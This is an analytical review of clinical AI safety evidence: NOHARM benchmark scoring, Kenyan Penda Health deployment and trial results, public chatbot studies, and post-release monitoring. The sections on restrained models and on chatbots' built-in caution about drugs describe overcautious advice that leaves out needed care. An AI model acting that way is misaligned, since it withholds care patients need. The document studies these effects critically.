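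In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026) says that Doximity's tool outperformed two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the same test. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer and gives no error rates, so the post shows only that the July figures no longer describe the best general models.

### When doing nothing looks safe

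In the July version of NOHARM, according to AMBOSS, a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any real system.

In the December version, doing nothing put more cases at risk of severe harm than the weakest models did, but it resulted in fewer severe errors in total. Both can be true because one case can contain several errors. Suppose three patients each need one critical action. An adviser who does nothing makes three severe errors, one per patient. A weak model recommends the critical action for two of them, but for the third it omits the action and recommends three dangerous drugs. It makes four severe errors but endangers only one patient.

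Such a reversal requires errors of commission, because an adviser who does nothing already makes every possible error of omission. Evaluators should report both the share of cases with at least one harmful error and the total number of harmful errors. The share better reflects what matters to patients, since someone who has already received one potentially fatal recommendation isn't much worse off after a second. The total shows how many mistakes a supervising doctor would have to catch.

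Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because a primary-care doctor without AI would have some plan for the patient even if no specialist were available. Wu and colleagues compared the models with such plans in a randomised study of 101 physicians.

### Why very cautious models scored worse

In the December version, the models with the most Restraint were less safe than those with a moderate amount. A model that recommends little has few chances to suggest something dangerous, but it also leaves more out, and severe harm came mainly from omissions. If a model told the man with the insulin pump only to get a urine test, its Restraint would be 100%, but its Completeness would be 20% and its Safety 0, because it would have missed his girlfriend's treatment and his blood tests.

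The 2026 versions found the same weakness. In the first revision, every model had lower recall than precision, and recall improved as answers got longer. In the July version, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones (the correlation between that share and performance was −0.77).

A benchmark that penalizes omissions will encourage models to list everything, so Wu and colleagues subtract points for length. The models ranked in almost the same order with and without this penalty (a Spearman correlation above 0.99). That result doesn't show what length is best for a busy doctor, who may not read as far as the fifth sensible test on a list.

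One can also reasonably object to calling all these omissions errors. Many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, such as telling a patient which symptoms should bring her back. An answer to a doctor may leave these out because doctors are expected to do them anyway, although the prompts asked for complete advice. Wu and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that the error may lie less in the model's answer than in a doctor's decision to treat it as complete. The same omission would matter more for a patient at home, who has no doctor to fill the gap.

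If omissions are the main problem, having a second model revise the answer should help. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own answers, revise other models' answers, or combine several answers into one. Revising another model's answer beat revising their own by 2.6 percentage points. But which model wrote the final version mattered more, and a weak one could cancel the benefit.

### Exam scores and harm

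The versions also differ on how well exam scores predict safety. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported only a moderate correlation between Safety and established tests of general ability and medical knowledge (r between 0.61 and 0.64). The first 2026 revision gives R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for:

| Median R² with other benchmarks | All models | Top half of models |
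|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted F1 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Case harm rate | 0.53 | 0.09 |

An R² of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of 0.79, so the relation across all models was stronger than in December, but it nearly disappeared among the better models. The paper concludes that safety "decoupled" from other abilities at the frontier. The July version omits the comparison from its abstract and figures.

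Part of the drop is expected, because looking at only half of the models narrows the range of quality, which lowers a correlation. If both scores followed a bell curve, keeping only the top half on one of them would lower an R² of 0.62 to about 0.37, and one of 0.53 to about 0.29. The observed values are even lower, but they come from around a dozen models whose harm rates are uncertain by several points, and that noise would also lower R².

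Exam scores seem fairly useful for choosing between a very weak model and a strong one, but not between two leading models. This holds whether exam performance and safety are less closely related among the best models or the tests are too coarse to show the connection.

### How the rules for severity affect the rate

NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise, the severity drops by one grade, so an action rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as a moderate omission. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* instead kept the more severe label when its two raters disagreed.

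The measured rate of severe harm depends heavily on how many raters must agree. Suppose each rater independently recognises 80% of the truly severe errors. If all three raters must agree, 0.8³ = 51% of those errors will be counted as severe. If only one of two raters must recognise an error, 1 − 0.2² = 96% will be. The same advice could therefore have nearly twice the measured severe-harm rate under the second rule.

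NOHARM's strict rule prevents one unusually alarmed specialist from raising a model's published rate, but it probably makes the rates too low by an individual doctor's standards. Evaluators could avoid choosing a single threshold by publishing three rates, requiring one, two or three raters respectively to call an error severe.

The experts' reported agreement of 95.5% covers both appropriate and inappropriate actions, and it counts three ratings as concordant if they span no more than two points. Three experts who rate an action 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreeing. They all think a doctor should take the action, but they rate the harm of leaving it out as mild, moderate and severe, respectively. Agreement on the severity grade would be a better figure for a harm benchmark.

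### Dangers that are not on the list

Like a rubric, NOHARM can only deduct points for what its list covers, and eight language models wrote the first draft of that list. If all eight left out an essential step or a dangerous idea, nobody may have rated it. Asking the models for bad ideas as well as good ones makes such gaps less likely. Evaluators can look for remaining gaps by having a clinician read the recommendations that matched nothing on the list.

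The ratings also reflect the habits of specialists at academic hospitals. Wu and colleagues gave cases to specialists from different institutions when possible, and removed advice that made sense only at Stanford. But a specialist with easy access to a scanner may still rate an MRI as essential when a rural doctor would reasonably watch and wait.

All the cases are outpatient questions, mostly puzzling but not urgent. In 61% of them, the reviewers added missing details or made minor changes to the recommendations. The model has to answer in one turn and can't look at the chart. So the rates don't apply to emergency departments, where delay is more dangerous, or to simple complaints.

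NOHARM measures potential harm, because no patient received the advice. A doctor might have ignored it, a pharmacist might have stopped the prescription, or the feared complication might not have occurred. The benchmark can show which models leave out critical steps more often, but measuring how many people are worse off requires a study with patients.

Expert ratings are also expensive, and each new case needs about 127 of them, which makes it hard to add other specialties or keep replacing old cases. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes having several models rate the harm instead, which would make larger tests possible. It also adds psychological harm, economic harm and loss of autonomy, which NOHARM leaves out. But judging whether advice could kill someone is much harder than matching it to a list, so the models' ratings would themselves need to be checked against clinicians' ratings.

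### A low average with dangerous exceptions

Some studies report harm as an average score, which can make rare disasters hard to see. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covered 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 used each patient's earlier notes to write the record of the senior physician's first ward round, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan. Three senior emergency physicians compared these records with the ones doctors had written, without knowing the source of each.

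They rated potential harm from 0 to 7, using a scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A 0 means no potential for harm, a 4 means potential for permanent harm, and a 7 means potential for death.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (5–25, higher is better) | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
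| Average harm (0–7) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Records with harm of 4 or more | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had the best quality score, the most errors and the most high-harm records. Thorough lists of possible diagnoses and careful remarks on prognosis raised its quality score, but they don't make up for leaving out a sign of deterioration. Its average harm score of 0.82 is below the level for mild, passing discomfort, so a reader who saw only the averages would think the records harmless.

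The eight dangerous records change that average so little that few readers would notice. If each had a harm score of exactly 4, together they would add 32/256 = 0.125 points, and removing them would lower the average from 0.82 to about 0.72.

The study's significance tests need correcting, however. Zhu and colleagues report that average harm did not differ between the groups (P = 0.38) but that the number of high-harm records did (P = 0.02). Their own figures give the opposite result. The usual test for a difference in averages, applied to the published averages, standard deviations and 256 records per group, gives F ≈ 12.6, far beyond chance. The high-harm counts of 8, 5 and 2 give a chi-square of about 3.7 (P ≈ 0.16).

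The physicians' records were therefore less harmful on average, but their lower number of dangerous records could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the rate of dangerous records runs from about 1.4% to 6.1% for DeepSeek and from about 0.1% to 2.8% for the physicians. A fourfold difference is worrying, but 256 patients are too few to confirm it. A larger study would need to count the records at each level of harm and have a clinician describe the worst ones, since a wrong antidote and a wrong level of nursing care require different safeguards.

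## Testing the advice when clinicians and patients use it

Patients' safety depends on how people use the model as well as on its answers, but scoring answers to complete, written cases measures only the answers. A senior physician may cross out a wrong antidote in a draft record before it harms anyone, and a patient may not follow correct advice. The man with the insulin pump might never tell the chatbot about his diabetes, which is the reason to avoid ciprofloxacin. He might read that his girlfriend needs treatment and put off telling her. A busy nurse might accept the wrong drug because the rest of the answer looked right.

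### Stages of testing

McKinney and colleagues describe a series of tests that give progressively stronger evidence. Researchers first test the model on old cases, then run it silently on live cases without showing clinicians its output, and finally compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial. Many projects add a stage before the trial in which clinicians use the model and experts review what happens.

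| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model receives live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its advice | Whether the advice holds up on real, incomplete records | How people would react to it |
| Reviewed deployment | People use the model, and experts check all or some of its answers | Which advice people follow, and errors that nobody foresaw | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
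| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the model | Its effect on care and on patients' health | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

Silent running is good at finding technical faults, such as a record system that fails to pass on the allergy list. Before it begins, the evaluators should decide what they will do if the model flags a danger that the doctor has missed.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study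 had no comparison group, and its safety results apply only to the chatbot with physicians watching.

### The Kenyan deployment

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2024 the company added an AI Consult button to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed it, their notes went, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Between July and September, clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%).

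In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| The advice fitted local guidelines, fully or mostly | 1,455 | 99% |
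| The advice contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| The advice contained an actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice reached the final notes, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| The advice fully removed a risk in the first notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| The advice partly removed such a risk | 51 | 3.5% |
| The clinician changed nothing because of the advice | 917 | 62% |

According to the paper's abstract, the advice "fully mitigated" a risk in 118 records (8.0%), but the results section shows that 67 of these were full successes and 51 were partial.

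The 99% guideline fit and the 7.8% harm rate are compatible because the reviewers judged guideline fit for the response as a whole, accepting "mostly" as good enough, while a single bad item made a response harmful. A response with seven sound suggestions and one antibiotic that the child doesn't need can therefore meet both criteria. Only 14 responses failed to fit the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones fitted them. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine (54 responses). The next was leaving out a critical possible diagnosis (37), which need not conflict with anything in the response.

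Even when few individual recommendations are harmful, an answer that contains many of them is more likely to include a harmful one. If each recommendation independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, 7.7% of answers with eight recommendations would contain at least one harmful recommendation (1 − 0.99⁸).

Hallucinations were a poor indicator of dangerous advice. Some were misread abbreviations, as when the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A clinician would notice that error at once but could miss a recommendation for an unnecessary antibiotic, because it looks like ordinary advice.

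The reviewers classed 37 of the harmful responses as major concerns and 78 as minor. The count of major concerns is uncertain because one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37, and a later audit found that many were judgement calls. At least one doctor reviewed each record, but only a tenth of the records had a second, independent review.

### Did clinicians prefer the bad advice?

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% appears to come from dividing the 118 cases where clinicians acted on beneficial advice by all 547 records with a safety concern, whether or not the model gave useful advice about it. Clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362 cases, so a closer estimate is 118/(118 + 362) = 25%.

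The gap is still large, but clinicians may not have found bad advice more convincing. Most of the major concerns in the audit were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by changing nothing, while following good advice usually means rewriting the plan. Clinicians who seldom edit their notes would therefore seem to favour harmful advice. Future studies should separate errors that the model introduced from clinicians' errors that it failed to correct, because the remedies differ.

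Penda's clinical quality team checked later records and incident reports for the cases with harmful advice and found no patient harmed by it. But the advice reached the notes in only 67 cases, so the true rate of harm could still be about 4%, and a patient who got worse may have gone to another clinic. The deployment also cannot show that AI Consult did more good than harm, because it had no comparison group of similar consultations without the tool.

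### A trial with patients' outcomes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used the first version of Penda's system in only about 60% of visits. Penda then redesigned it to check the notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version at the same 16 clinics. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025. The team randomised clinicians instead of patients because clinicians might use what they had learned from the model when treating patients assigned to care without it.

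The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with the same problem, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and two doctors judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55–1.08), a difference that could be due to chance.

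The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients without the model and 90 with it, while another supplied 401 without it and 1,088 with it. The adjusted result is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant. Still, comparing colleagues within the same clinic is sensible, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a big benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

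The care that clinicians recorded improved. Doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the model. Part of the improvement may be better writing, since clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but correct antibiotic use didn't measurably change.

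Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe in 92% of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed 77% of the alerts at least in part, yet the reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Presumably many clinicians followed only part of some good advice. A more insistent interface did not stop clinicians from ignoring advice.

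### Why the trial can't rule out rare harm

Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. In an unplanned analysis, 14 patients died or went into hospital in the group with the model, compared with 17 in the group without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the model could have cut the odds of death or hospital admission by 70% or nearly doubled them.

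The standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, shows how large a trial would have to be to do better. For 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rate without the model is p₁ = 0.37%, detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 95,000 patients per group. Randomising by clinician raises this number further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated that more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and decided not to extend the trial.

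McKinney and colleagues explain that deaths matter most but have many causes besides the model's advice, while the quality of a treatment plan is easier to trace to the advice but matters less by itself. A trial should therefore report both.

### One hundred and one physicians with and without AI

More highly trained doctors also leave good advice unused. In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician handled two cases with ordinary resources such as internet search but no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on one group having better doctors. The same judge that scored the models scored the 606 plans, using the same severity-weighted F1.

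Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it. The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they used the assistant little. Only 72 of the 101 sent the GPT-5.4 assistant a message, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more messages didn't score higher.

A second reason, visible in the transcripts, is that the physicians often omitted appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers. So each contained appropriate actions that the other lacked.

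This doesn't mean that doctors should copy everything a model suggests. NOHARM's judge credits only the steps a plan states, and physicians may leave more unsaid than models do, so differences in writing may explain some of the gap. The physicians also had no real patient to examine or question.

The fairest estimate of the benefit compares cases by the condition they were randomly assigned to. Physicians who actually used AI had a larger advantage over those who didn't, but they may also have been more careful or had easier cases.

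### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients at home know less medicine than clinicians, so they are less able to fill gaps in advice or recognise when it is bad. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

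| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66–73% | – |
| Participants' final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group and the chatbot users chose the right level of care about equally often, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly.

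The table shows two separate failures. First, the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. Second, relevant conditions came up in about 70% of conversations but in under 35% of participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were barely able to pick out the correct ones.

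Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice drastically. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam scores nor results with simulated patients predicted how real participants would do. The team tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When language models played the participants, they did better than real people, and their results varied less. Tests like CRAFT-MD, in which a model plays the patient, may therefore overestimate how well a model works with real patients, since the simulated ones probably describe their symptoms more clearly.

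All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. But the participants left out information and failed to use some of the advice they got, and those problems don't depend only on a model's medical knowledge. The 101 physicians had the second problem with a much newer model.

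### Newer studies of patients

Researchers still have little direct evidence on what patients do with a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 138 studies of chatbots for patients and the public. The largest group covered seeking health information, and most of those studies collected either ratings of the chatbot's answers or people's impressions.

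A newer test gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites the test's finding that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context, which a single-response test leaves out. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that conversation makes the advice safe. Participants in Bean's study could send as many messages as they liked and still did badly.

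*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) observed real users. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults in its health app and randomly assigned them either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the specialised versions more comprehensive than the basic one and about as safe, and people who used them more often felt ready for the visit. However, every group had a chatbot, so the study does not repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison. Users also answered the survey right after the conversation, and feeling prepared may not lead to better care.

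*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, where the booking system randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The researchers worry that chatbots' built-in caution about drugs could lead patients to want fewer medicines and more tests when they see the doctor. Each cautious answer might get a good safety rating, yet together the answers could shift care in a harmful direction. Detecting that shift requires comparing what happens to patients with and without the chatbot.

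### Monitoring after release

A trial tests one version of a system, which developers may replace within months. Both Kenyan studies tested "GPT-4o", but the trial used the May 2025 release with a new prompt and interface, so the other study's 7.8% rate of harmful advice doesn't apply to the version in the trial. Before each update, a hospital should run the old and new versions several times on the same private cases, including past failures, and have a clinician read every answer in which the recommended action changes.

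The software around the model needs testing too. During the Kenyan trial, a faulty setting gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult. A similar fault could hide the red alerts.

Once the system is running, clinicians should regularly review a random sample of its answers, including ones that nobody has complained about. If the first version of AI Consult were still handling about 400 consultations a day, reviewing 1% of them would take 120 reviews a month and find about nine harmful responses. An alarm set at 16 harmful responses a month would go off falsely about once every 40 months, and would catch a doubling of the harm rate within a month about 80% of the time. For major concerns alone, at 2.5% of responses, a similar alarm would catch a doubling within a month only about 40% of the time. Reviewers can improve detection by reading extra cases involving high-risk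 drugs, children or emergency symptoms, and reporting those results separately.

Error reports can reveal serious harm that is too rare to appear in the sample. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people report only the errors they notice. The man with the insulin pump won't report that the chatbot didn't mention treating his girlfriend if he doesn't know that she needed treatment. A clinic can look for unreported errors by checking which patients came back with the same complaint, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to ask users what happened after they got the advice.

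Model judges can help sort the answers and reports, and McKinney and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the judges' decisions. Incomplete reports can be hard to sort. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on reports of patient-safety events. The leading models usually reach the right verdict on a report but handle gaps in it inconsistently, and some openly available models scored as low as 36.5% on detecting missing information. If a report says only "patient given wrong dose, now fine", someone needs to find out which drug was given, how much, and whether the medical model suggested that dose.

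Penda's own quality team decided whether harmful advice had injured anyone in the 2024 deployment. Such a team knows the clinics and can act quickly, but its employer has an interest in the answer. The trial had stronger safeguards because its investigators had to report every serious event to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it, and the board could recommend stopping the trial.

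Outside a trial, there is no such board unless someone sets one up. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the trial's product was outside its remit, and Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers will monitor their systems continuously unless regulators require it. A hospital that buys such a system can require continuous monitoring in the contract. Clinicians outside the project should review serious cases, and a named person should have the authority to switch the system off without the developer's agreement.
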